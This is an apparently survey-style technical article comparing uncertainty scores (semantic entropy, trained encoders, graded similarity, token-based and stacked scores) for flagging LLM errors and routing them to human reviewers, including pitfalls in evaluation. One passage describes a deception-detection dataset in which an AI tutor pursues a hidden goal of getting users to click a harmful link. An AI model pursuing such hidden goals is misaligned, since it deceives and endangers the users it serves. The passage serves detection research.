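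The sentence encoder gave contradictory answers a similarity score of 0.91 and some equivalent ones 0.36, so no single threshold can sort both kinds of pair correctly. A score of 0.91 for contradictory answers would not be a problem if equivalent ones always scored higher, such as 0.99. The encoder responds to shared topic and phrasing, which contradictory answers to the same question usually have.

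To train a better comparison, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A larger model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, and trained the encoder on triples: a right answer $a$, another right answer $p$, and a wrong answer $n$. The encoder reads the question with one answer and produces a vector $\phi$ of length 1. Training minimises

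$$\max\big(0,\; \phi_a \cdot \phi_n - \phi_a \cdot \phi_p + 0.2\big),$$

which is zero once the two right answers are more similar to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. Because the wrong answer responds to the same question, often in the same style, the encoder has to attend to the fact that differs. When the wrong answers came from other questions instead, the final AUROC was 0.705 rather than 0.759.

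They then put the encoder into seven existing scores and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. The encoder improved 120 of the 126 results. The best score with a borrowed comparison had a mean AUROC of 0.68, and the best with the new encoder had 0.76. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The encoder took about 0.03 seconds per question, while the entailment model took more than a second because it has to process the 20 answers in pairs instead of once each.

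The gain is large partly because the baseline was weak. The prompts set no limit on the length or form of the answers, which makes them harder for an entailment model to compare, and semantic entropy scored only 0.49 on one dataset before the change. Farquhar and colleagues had reported 0.79 on brief sentences. The aggregation method also matters more than the paper's argument suggests. With the entailment model still comparing the answers, replacing semantic entropy with a graded score raised the mean AUROC from 0.61 to 0.68, which is more than half the improvement that semantic entropy got from the new encoder.

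Another doubt is that the encoder might learn to place wrong answers far apart and right ones close together, because its training never presents two wrong answers as an equivalent pair. This would raise the AUROC without making the encoder better at recognising equivalent meanings. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input, and they show that it gives a similarity score of 0.98 to two sentences naming Madrid as France's capital. That score is right, but it is one example about a very familiar fact. A test on many pairs of matching wrong answers would settle the question.

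### Sameness depends on the question

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on what the user asked. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equivalent if the question was about the year, but not if it was about the date. Removing the question from the trained encoder's input lowered its mean AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742, a small drop that occurred in all 18 combinations.

Simply adding the question to an ordinary entailment model's input can make the model worse at matching answers. When Pishehvar and colleagues put each answer into a template with the question before testing for entailment, the model failed to match answers with nearly identical text. They attribute this to the unfamiliar format, and removing the template solved the problem.

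They also found that extra detail could hide agreement. When they asked for the capital of Australia, several samples named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. The entailment test correctly classified these answers as not all equivalent, and the entropy was at its maximum even though nearly every sample gave the right capital. To fix this, they extracted a short answer from each sample and grouped the short answers.

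That suits a system that uses only the short answer. If the user will read the whole reply, the invented history is an error, and comparing only the capital will not detect it. The trained encoder has the same limitation by design, since it is trained to ignore whatever doesn't affect the answer.

### Graded similarity

Grouping also requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair. As Liang and colleagues note, sorting answers into classes assumes that sameness is transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Near matches break this rule. Suppose three answers give a distance as 50, 52 and 54 kilometres, and the software matches answers that differ by up to 2 kilometres. If 52 comes first, both of the others match it and the entropy is 0. If 50 comes first, 52 joins it, but 54 doesn't match 50 and starts a new class, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. Such conflicts are rare among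 short answers. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions with five answers each and found fewer than 0.03 wrongly joined pairs per question, and about as few wrongly separated ones.

The more common problem is lost information. A class for "1998" and another for "1 October 1998" count as much towards the entropy as classes for 1998 and 2003. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, therefore skip the grouping and use the similarities directly. Their nearest-neighbour entropy for $N$ answers is

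$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(y_i, y_j)}{t}\right),$$

where $f$ is the similarity of two answers and $t$ sets how strongly close matches dominate. The inner sum is large when an answer has close neighbours, so a higher score means more uncertainty. Take three answers, two of them identical, with $t = 1$ and a similarity of 1 for identical answers. If the third has a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the score is −2.01. If its similarity is 0, the score is −1.76. Three identical answers would score −2.10, so the near match counts as almost unanimous, whereas grouping could give 0.92 bits in both of the first two cases.

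Nguyen and colleagues prove that count-based semantic entropy is a special case of this formula, in which all answers in a class are equally similar and answers in different classes have no similarity. The extra detail matters most when there are many classes. With a Llama 3.1 model, the number of classes rose with answer length (rank correlation 0.83). When all ten answers to a question are in separate classes, count-based semantic entropy is always 3.32 bits, so it cannot rank those questions.

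Kernel language entropy is the other main graded method. It links every pair of answers, weighting each link according to the entailment model's output. It then spreads similarity along the links and computes the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. Kernel Token Contradiction does much the same for single tokens. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores for detecting errors, and kernel language entropy ranked among the top three, while nearest-neighbour entropy came sixth.

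The choice of similarity measure may explain part of that difference. The version of nearest-neighbour entropy that McCabe and colleagues tested measures similarity by the words two answers share, so it would rate "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" as close. A graded score needs no threshold, but it still depends on how similarity is measured. Grouping answers does require a threshold, and with the trained encoder, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of count-based entropy from 0.66 to 0.75.

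### What ten samples miss

Even perfect software can only group the answers it receives. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10%, ten samples will all show the first meaning in 35% of cases, and the measured entropy will be 0 instead of the true 0.47 bits. Samples are more likely to miss a meaning when there are more possible meanings. If a model's answers have five possible meanings, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, ten samples miss the rarest one about 40% of the time.

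Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. The Good–Turing method, which they also use, relies on the species caught only once. If many have turned up just once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. For $N$ answers with $K$ observed meanings, $n_1$ of which occur exactly once, it estimates that the observed meanings cover a share $1 - n_1/N$ of the probability. Dividing $K$ by this share gives an estimate of the total number of meanings:

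$$\hat K = \frac{K}{1 - n_1/N} = \frac{KN}{N - n_1}.$$

Suppose ten answers have five meanings, which occur 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Then $\hat K = 5 \times 10 / (10 - 3) = 7.1$, which suggests about two unseen meanings. In the earlier Australian example, where the counts were 6, 3 and 1, the estimate is 3.3. A related correction for entropy uses the same coverage and gives extra weight to meanings that ten samples could easily have missed. It raises the semantic entropy in the Australian example from 1.30 to 1.53 bits.

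The formula fails in two cases that matter for escalation. If every answer has a different meaning, it divides by zero. If no meaning occurs exactly once, it leaves the count unchanged, so ten unanimous answers still count as one meaning. It can also amplify grouping errors. If the software wrongly separates one of ten equivalent answers from the rest, the observed count is 2 and the corrected count is 2.2, although the true count is 1.

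McCabe and colleagues avoid the division by zero with a second estimate, which computes a fractional number of meanings from the entailment probabilities. They use whichever estimate is larger. Across five models and four datasets, the resulting entropy from ten samples was always closer to the value from 100 samples than the uncorrected entropy was.

Estimating entropy more accurately did not reliably improve error detection. In the same comparison of eleven scores, the plain Good–Turing count and the entropy corrected with it fell in the bottom group, along with uncorrected semantic entropy. The combined estimates did better, but so did the fractional count alone, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the graded comparison and little from allowing for unseen meanings.

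*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) found a similar result for a newer correction. The correction greatly reduced the error of entropy estimates in simulations, and it detected wrong answers with a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. But four other estimators did just as well, with AUROCs that differed by at most about 0.00055. One reason may be that ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes. Every estimator that uses only those sizes ranks the same 42 cases, and most sensible formulas will put them in much the same order.

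### Using the probability of what was not sampled

The Bayesian estimator by Ciosek and colleagues uses the probabilities of the sampled strings as well as counts of their meanings. It matched earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples. It can give different scores to two questions even when all the sampled answers to each agree, and it works with a single sample, when there is nothing to group. It also reserves some probability for meanings that have not appeared, using 200 earlier questions to estimate how many meanings are likely. If it assumed two meanings and initially treated every split of probability between them as equally likely, ten answers with the same meaning would leave an entropy estimate of 0.36 bits instead of 0.

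Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use the missing probability more directly. Their example question asks whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. They suppose that five sampled strings name George VI (in two spellings), "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. The strings have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another, where each is half as probable. Ordinary semantic entropy is 1.55 bits in both scenarios because it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

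The evidential method keeps the missing 0.2 or 0.6 and divides it equally among all the possibilities, including "some other answer". It also treats "queen elizabeth" as a vague answer and splits its probability between Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth:

| Possible answer | 0.2 missing | 0.6 missing |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| Another Elizabeth | 0.09 | 0.145 |
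| Edward VIII | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Some other answer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| **Entropy (bits)** | **1.83** | **2.20** |

Across 40 combinations of model and dataset, with five samples per question, this score beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than it lost. The margins were often small. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy.

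The evidential score can also separate some wrong answers from right ones when all the samples agree. A Falcon model wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff and correctly gave "albedo" as the term for a planet's reflectivity. Semantic entropy was 0 for both, while the evidential score was 0.47 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one.

However, the missing probability belongs to unsampled strings, and many of these may only reword an answer already in the sample. If a model consistently gives the same answer but could phrase it in hundreds of ways, most of the probability will go unsampled and the uncertainty score will be high. The correction therefore brings back some of the wording uncertainty that semantic entropy was meant to remove. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues limit the method to short answers because long ones have such low probabilities that the method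 would overstate their uncertainty.

### What better comparison cannot fix

Hoche and colleagues show that much of semantic entropy's weakness on free-form answers came from the software that compares them. Their trained encoder addresses that part of the criticism, at least for questions with one right answer. The training assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, so the method is less suited to requests with many right answers, such as naming a desert animal. If the encoder keeps "camel" and "jackal" apart, the entropy still rises even though both answers are right, and an encoder that learns to merge them is no longer measuring sameness of meaning.

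Comparing meanings more accurately also can't expose an error that the model makes consistently. If two sentences repeat the same error about Madrid, an encoder that better recognises their agreement will give that error lower entropy. Taking more samples doesn't always help either. In *Anchor and Check*, semantic entropy detected errors no better with ten samples than with five.

To find out which problem is larger, an operator can group the sampled answers to a few hundred questions by hand and recompute the score. If the AUROC hardly changes, better grouping software will not help.

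## Which score catches more errors for the same amount of review?

Most comparisons come from papers that each used different models, questions and ways of marking answers, so their figures can rarely be compared directly. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) computed thirteen scores, including some they invented, from the same sampled answers. They work at BNY, a bank, and designed the comparison with reviewers in mind, since a missed error can harm a customer and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. Besides AUROC, they report how many wrong answers each score catches while flagging no more than a fixed share of correct answers, from 1% to 15%.

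### Thirteen scores on the same answers

The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each normally answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4.1 judged which answers were wrong. Six of the seven datasets have between 154 and 200 examples, and the seventh has 30. The results cover 26 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset, because Llama 3.3 cannot read images and got every set of questions about long documents wrong, which left no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

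When a model got a question wrong, its sampled answers often all fell into one equivalence class, which makes standard semantic entropy zero. This happened for 39% of wrong answers on AmbigQA, 99% on a set of financial summaries, and shares in between on the other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. TopK is the study's token-based score, and the graded score measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into classes.

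| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Reading amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
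| Questions about long documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On SQuAD, the finance questions and the cheques, semantic entropy was no better than chance, while TopK reached 0.72 to 0.81. The two were about equal on AmbigQA, where semantic entropy did slightly better with GPT-5.1, at 0.71 compared with 0.68. This is a little surprising, because many AmbigQA questions have several valid answers. One asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as right. Disagreement between answers was evidently still related to errors on these questions.

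TopK also misses some errors. Among questions whose answers all fell into one class, Pawar and colleagues compared the TopK scores of wrong answers with the median score of right ones. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers scored below that median, which means TopK rated them as more certain than the typical right answer. A score with no information would put 50% below it. The 56% must come from SQuAD, the only dataset where wrong answers had a lower median score than right ones.

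### What the token-based score measured

TopK adds two quantities. For answer $i$, let $H_i$ be the mean next-token entropy over the candidates that the provider returns, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and let $\bar\ell_i$ be the mean log-probability of the tokens produced. For $N$ answers,

$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i).$$

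The software requested five candidates per token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. Rescaling gives a single candidate a probability of 1, so its entropy is zero and only the variance remains. The variance is 0.08 if three answers have mean log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.2 and −0.8, and zero if all the answers are identical.

In the GPT-5.4 results, the "token-based" score measures how much the model's confidence varied from one sampled answer to the next. It is closer to other measures of variation across samples than to next-token entropy, and it needs as many samples as semantic entropy. All thirteen scores require more than one answer, so the results don't show whether mean entropy or perplexity would have done as well. Those two scores need little compute, which is what makes token probabilities attractive for escalation.

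More candidates would probably have helped on some datasets. Pawar and colleagues recomputed TopK with fewer candidates for GPT-4.1-mini, which had returned all five. On the finance questions, TopK's AUROC was 0.62 with one candidate, 0.72 with three and 0.74 with five. On SQuAD, it stayed at 0.46.

The semantic entropy results need a similar qualification, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers using embeddings instead of the entailment test that Kuhn and colleagues used. An answer joined a class if its similarity to the first member reached a threshold, set separately for each dataset at between 0.80 and 0.95. One wrong answer to a finance question gave the date as December 15, 2021 instead of December 15, 2022. An entailment model should separate those dates, but their embeddings may be nearly identical. Using another encoder, Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91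 between contradictory answers. Scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable, but 0.91 is above the threshold for five of these seven datasets.

The graded score uses the same embeddings without the threshold, so comparing the two columns shows the threshold's effect. Without it, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.77 on the cheques and 0.75 on the financial summaries. GPT-5.4's answers did differ on those tasks, but the grouping hid it. On the finance questions and SQuAD, removing the threshold made little difference, so either the embeddings missed the relevant details or the model was repeating its errors. The study is therefore strong evidence against semantic entropy with coarse grouping, but weaker evidence against measuring disagreement in meaning.

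### Combining the two kinds of evidence

If the scores miss different errors, a combination should catch more. Pawar and colleagues tested three ways to combine them. CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the uncertainty of the answer to be released, $y^*$, by its average dissimilarity to the sampled answers:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = u(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1 - s(y^*, y_i)\big].$$

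Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $u$ is the negative log-probability of the answer, either summed over its tokens or averaged. The score is the product of $u$ and the average dissimilarity, so an answer with $u = 3$ and an average dissimilarity of 0.1 scores 0.3, and one with $u = 1$ and a dissimilarity of 0.4 scores 0.4. An answer that every sample repeats word for word scores zero, however improbable its tokens are. If the samples reword the answer, their similarity drops slightly below 1 and the token probabilities affect the score again.

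The gated score uses semantic entropy when the samples fall into at least two meaning classes. When there is only one class, semantic entropy is zero, so the score uses a classifier trained on token features, such as the gap between the two most probable candidates. But the classifier outputs a probability, which isn't directly comparable to entropy. A nine-to-one split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.33 in natural-log units, so it would rank below a unanimous answer with a 40% predicted chance of error, and the method doesn't ensure that this order is right.

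The stacked score avoids this by using one classifier for all the inputs. The classifier compresses the semantic scores, the number of classes and dozens of token features into at most 15 features, then uses logistic regression to predict whether the answer is wrong. Pawar and colleagues trained the stacked classifier on four-fifths of a dataset, usually about 160 labelled examples, and trained the gated one on only those examples whose sampled answers formed a single class. They tested both on the remaining fifth.

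| Family of scores | Versions tested | Trained on labelled answers | Best or tied for best, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | 3 | Yes | 11 |
| CoCoA | 2 | No | 7 |
| TopK | 1 | No | 5 |
| Gated | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Semantic entropy and its variants | 5 | No | 1 |

The counts add up to 27 rather than 26 because one comparison was a tie. The best stacked version was within 0.05 of the leading AUROC in 20 of the 26 comparisons. This somewhat overstates how well stacking would do in practice, because an operator has to pick one of the three versions before seeing the results. Still, having several versions didn't guarantee a lead, since the semantic family had five and led only once.

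The stacked score was weakest on AmbigQA, where CoCoA led for all four models. With GPT-4.1-mini, the stacked score reached only 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.67 for CoCoA. The gated score had an AUROC of 0.41 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, which is worse than chance. Training helps only if the labelled examples resemble later questions, and the study didn't test a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on. CoCoA and TopK don't need training, but an operator still has to calibrate their thresholds on representative data.

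### How stable the ranking is

The ranking of the scores also changed with the false-positive budget. When the scores could flag only 1% to 3% of right answers, TopK caught the most errors on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, the stacked score caught the most on the finance questions and SQuAD, and the gated score caught the most on the cheques. At higher budgets, CoCoA caught more errors than TopK on AmbigQA. When the budget rose from 5% to 15%, the scores caught many more errors on the finance questions, SQuAD and the cheques, but hardly any more on the financial summaries or the long documents, where the extra review would mostly have turned up right answers.

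The datasets are too small for results at the strictest budgets to mean much. Pawar and colleagues measured each budget on a fifth of a dataset at a time, or about 40 questions. Even if all 40 answers were right, flagging one would give a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so budgets of 1% and 2% allow no false alarms. The result then depends on the single right answer with the highest score. For the long documents, a fifth is six questions, so even the 15% budget allows no false alarms.

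On every dataset, the confidence interval of the leading score overlapped that of at least one other score. For GPT-4.1-mini on the finance questions, the best stacked version had an AUROC of 0.75 (interval 0.67 to 0.82), and TopK had 0.74 (0.66 to 0.81). On the long documents, the ranking depended on how the AUROC was calculated. Averaging the AUROCs of the five parts put the gated score first, but pooling the predictions before computing one AUROC put CoCoA first.

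More worryingly, when Pawar and colleagues generated GPT-4.1-mini's answers again, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31, far below the original interval of 0.51 to 0.70. The configuration may have differed between the runs, but an operator's configuration changes too. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the average AUROC of the stacked scores from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA but raised it from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA.

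### How the marking of answers can favour a score

Random mistakes in marking answers make every uncertainty score look closer to chance. Mistakes that depend on the same thing as a score are more harmful, because they can make that score look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that answer length can cause this by affecting both the marking and the score.

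Sequence log-probability tends to rank longer answers as more uncertain, and many common marking methods also penalise length. One of them, ROUGE-L, scores an answer by how closely its words match the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. With a pass threshold of 0.5, ROUGE-L marks this correct answer wrong. Log-probability also ranks the answer as uncertain, so the evaluation counts it as a caught error even though it is correct.

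An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group is long. Ranking by length then finds errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the marking software marks every long right answer as wrong. It labels 30 answers right, all of them short, and 70 wrong, 50 of them long. Measured against these labels, ranking by length has an AUROC of 0.86, while a detector that perfectly separates the truly right answers from the truly wrong ones has an AUROC of only 0.79.

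Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven methods of marking answers, on four models and four datasets. Counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with proper uncertainty scores when the marking method used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model marked the answers. Language-model judges agreed best with human markers in a check of 450 answers, each marked by four people. Kuhn and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both marked answers by word overlap, so length may have affected some of their comparisons. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that every detector it tested did much worse under a language-model judge than under word overlap.

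That paper also proposes answer length as a simple and effective way to detect errors, which seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues' finding that it ranked last. Both can hold because the value of length depends on the task. Answers to SQuAD questions are short phrases copied from a passage, so a long answer may well indicate an error. Pawar and colleagues found that length was the strongest feature on SQuAD, but they warn that this may reflect the format of the task. The stacked score's good results on SQuAD may not carry over to questions that call for longer answers.

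Comparing outputs of similar length can show whether length explains one score's lead over another. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four length bands and reports AUROC in each. Its own detector scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in all four, and an outside judge scored between 0.89 and 0.97, so length can't explain the detector's lead. Both did worse on the longest tenth of outputs, where the detector scored 0.87 and the judge 0.80, but this group had only 31 examples.

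A researcher who tries several marking methods can also pick a favourable one. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could change the results. They counted how often each of 14 scores ranked among the top three, first using the average over several language-model judges and then using whichever marking method favoured that score most:

| Score | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable marking |
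|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Greedy single-answer score | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

Averaged across judges, semantic entropy is clearly better than the greedy single-answer score. When each score is given its most favourable marking, the two are about equal. Three of the paper's four authors had proposed the greedy score, so the comparison doesn't favour their own method.

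Language-model judges only partly solve the problem. The AUROC from a single judge had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, enough to reverse many of the rankings on individual datasets. Using four different judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Santilli and colleagues add that a judge may share errors with the uncertainty score if both use the same model. The judge in the BNY study was GPT-4.1, which is closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, so it may have accepted some of that model's mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend including tasks that software can check exactly, such as coding problems with tests. Even with these precautions, they found no score that was best for every type of task.

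### When people do the checking

One can test a ranking by correcting the highest-ranked outputs and measuring how much accuracy improves. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025) did this in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, for a task in which a model picks the Wikidata entry that a table cell refers to. They used 2,000 cells and five models, sampled ten answers per cell, and assumed that the reviewer was always right.

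For any amount of review, ranking cells by the entropy of the ten answers raised accuracy more than ranking them by perplexity. The answers came from a list, so software could tell almost perfectly whether two of them matched, unlike in the BNY comparison. A small model was trained to predict this entropy from the token probabilities of one answer, and ranking cells by its predictions raised accuracy by an amount between the other two. For the two most accurate models, the gain was close to that from the entropy of all ten answers.

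Consistent errors limit what any amount of sampling can achieve. In the table, the last column gives the cells for which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times:

| Model | Right all ten times | Wrong all ten times | Same wrong answer all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 18% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 19% | 10% |
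| TableLlama | 79% | 4% | 3% |

These cells make up more than half of the cells that were wrong every time for the two most accurate models, compared with 14% or less for the other three. Five models on one task are not enough to establish a trend, but this pattern would be expected if the errors that disappear as models improve are mostly those with high uncertainty.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reviewers' mistakes matter. The researchers collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual claims, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. More than 420 people, recruited online for their experience in checking AI output, answered the same questions, with at least three people per question. The researchers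 left 300 questions out of the routing test because the model got nearly all of them right.

The routing used the model's stated confidence, averaged over its samples and adjusted on a separate set of questions. Xu and colleagues also tried semantic entropy and agreement between samples, but stated confidence predicted correctness better. They didn't test token-level scores. On 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule, which also used the raters' own confidence, reached 69.3%.

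That is a gain of four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the true gain could well be zero. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which also limited the possible gain. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%, and routing by confidence achieved less than a twentieth of that improvement.

The confidence score was reasonably good at finding errors in general, with an AUROC of about 0.80 on the 191 questions where the model was least confident. But people found the same questions hard. Of the 122 in the test set, the model got 46 right and the majority of the raters got 43 right. Sending all 122 to the raters would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while the perfect reviewer that Bono and colleagues assumed would have raised it by 8.

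The raters helped more in detecting deception. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a harmful link. The raters noticed social manipulation that the model missed, but missed technical threats that it detected. Across the three deception datasets, all 39 versions of the confidence score, including those based on agreement between samples, had an AUROC close to 0.5, so an escalation system that relied on them would have sent cases to reviewers more or less at random.

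Showing reviewers the model's answers, as most escalation systems do, helped mainly when the model was right. Xu and colleagues gave a new group of people the low-confidence questions along with the model's two most likely answers and short explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. On the questions it had got wrong, people adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time.

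These people were not specialists, and the gap between them and the model was widest on puzzles and graduate-level science. A doctor reviewing medical answers would probably correct far more. Three of the four questions gained through routing came from a set that required looking up facts, where people could search the web and the model had to rely on memory. Reviewers may therefore add most when they have information the model lacks, which an uncertainty score computed from the model's own outputs cannot detect.

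## Do results on short answers hold for long texts, reasoning and agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions answered in a few words or a sentence. A long text mixes true and false claims, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and an agent takes many actions that depend on each other. A high-entropy token can mean something different in each setting.

### Long texts

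*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scored each entity, such as a name, date or citation, separately instead of giving a whole page one score. An entity's uncertainty was the highest score of any of its tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web to decide which entities in a model's answer had support.

They compared the usual scores with probes trained on about 25,000 labelled responses, most of them long. A linear probe only reads the model's hidden states, while the stronger version also trains small add-on modules inside the model. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

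| Score | Long factual texts | Long medical answers | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with add-on modules | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

All three uncertainty scores did worse on long texts than on trivia, and semantic entropy lost its usual advantage. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, token entropy's performance fell from 0.94 on trivia to 0.74 on long factual texts. In the 70-billion-parameter model's factual texts, with thresholds set to flag 10% of supported entities, token entropy caught 30% of the unsupported entities, semantic entropy 39%, and the two probes 65% and 72%.

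The probes' lead may be somewhat inflated, because the same labelling process produced both their training labels and the test labels for long texts. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A probe can learn to repeat the process's mistakes, which the test then counts as correct, while an untrained score can't learn them. On mathematics problems, which have reference answers, the probes led by less, and for the smaller Llama model semantic entropy slightly beat the linear probe. But these problems also differed from the training texts, so the results don't show how much of the lead on long texts comes from labelling errors.

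The experiment also tested whether probes trained on short answers work on long texts. They scored about 0.10 lower there than probes trained on long texts, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. Even the best probes are far from ready to serve as a safeguard. When the researchers used them to make a model decline doubtful questions, achieving a meaningful reduction in false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

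### What sets off false alarms

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results for token-level scores. Its benchmark, HalluEntity, divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 entities, including ordinary words such as "he". About 15% of the entities are false. Token probability and token entropy, both computed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, entropy caught 86% of the false entities, but only 17% of the entities it flagged were false. These figures imply that it flagged about three quarters of all entities.

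The result was poor partly because ChatGPT wrote the biographies while other models supplied the probabilities. The scores therefore reflect the probabilities Llama assigned to ChatGPT's words, which are only loosely related to ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues instead scored each model's own text.

Many false alarms came at the beginnings of sentences. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six, yet token probability indicated more uncertainty at the beginnings. In one biography, "Fernandinho began" was scored as more uncertain than "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" later on. A writer can start a sentence about a footballer in many ways, so the first words are hard to predict even for a model that has learned all the facts. By the end of the sentence, the context has narrowed the likely options, even when it has made a false one likely.

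Correct names also cause false alarms. Names are wrong more often than other words, but they are hard to predict even when they are right, and the scores don't distinguish correct names from wrong ones well.

Scores that account for context did better. Relevance weighting reached 0.67, although claim-conditioned probability stayed at 0.57. The best score, Focus, reached 0.78. It considers only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries forward uncertainty from earlier words that the model attends to. A doubtful club name early in a biography can therefore raise the score of a later sentence that depends on it. But when Focus caught 66% of the false entities, only 38% of its flags were correct.

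### Forks in a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose it can solve a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles, and gives the first word of each solution a probability of 0.5. The first word then has 1 bit of entropy, but if both methods lead to the right answer, a reviewer has nothing to correct.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined about a million tokens from reasoning chains and found that only a minority had high entropy. The paper calls these "forking tokens" because they often open different branches of the reasoning. In tests on competition mathematics, it also varied their sampling temperature separately from that of the other tokens, and concluded that forking tokens benefit from even more randomness. If so, a system that flagged every forking token would be flagging the places where variety helps the model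 most.

Most high-entropy tokens are not choices of strategy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens that plan the solution and compared them with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in that group, but they made up less than a tenth of it. Many of the others reflected variation in phrasing or calculation, and of these two, only variation in calculation would interest a reviewer.

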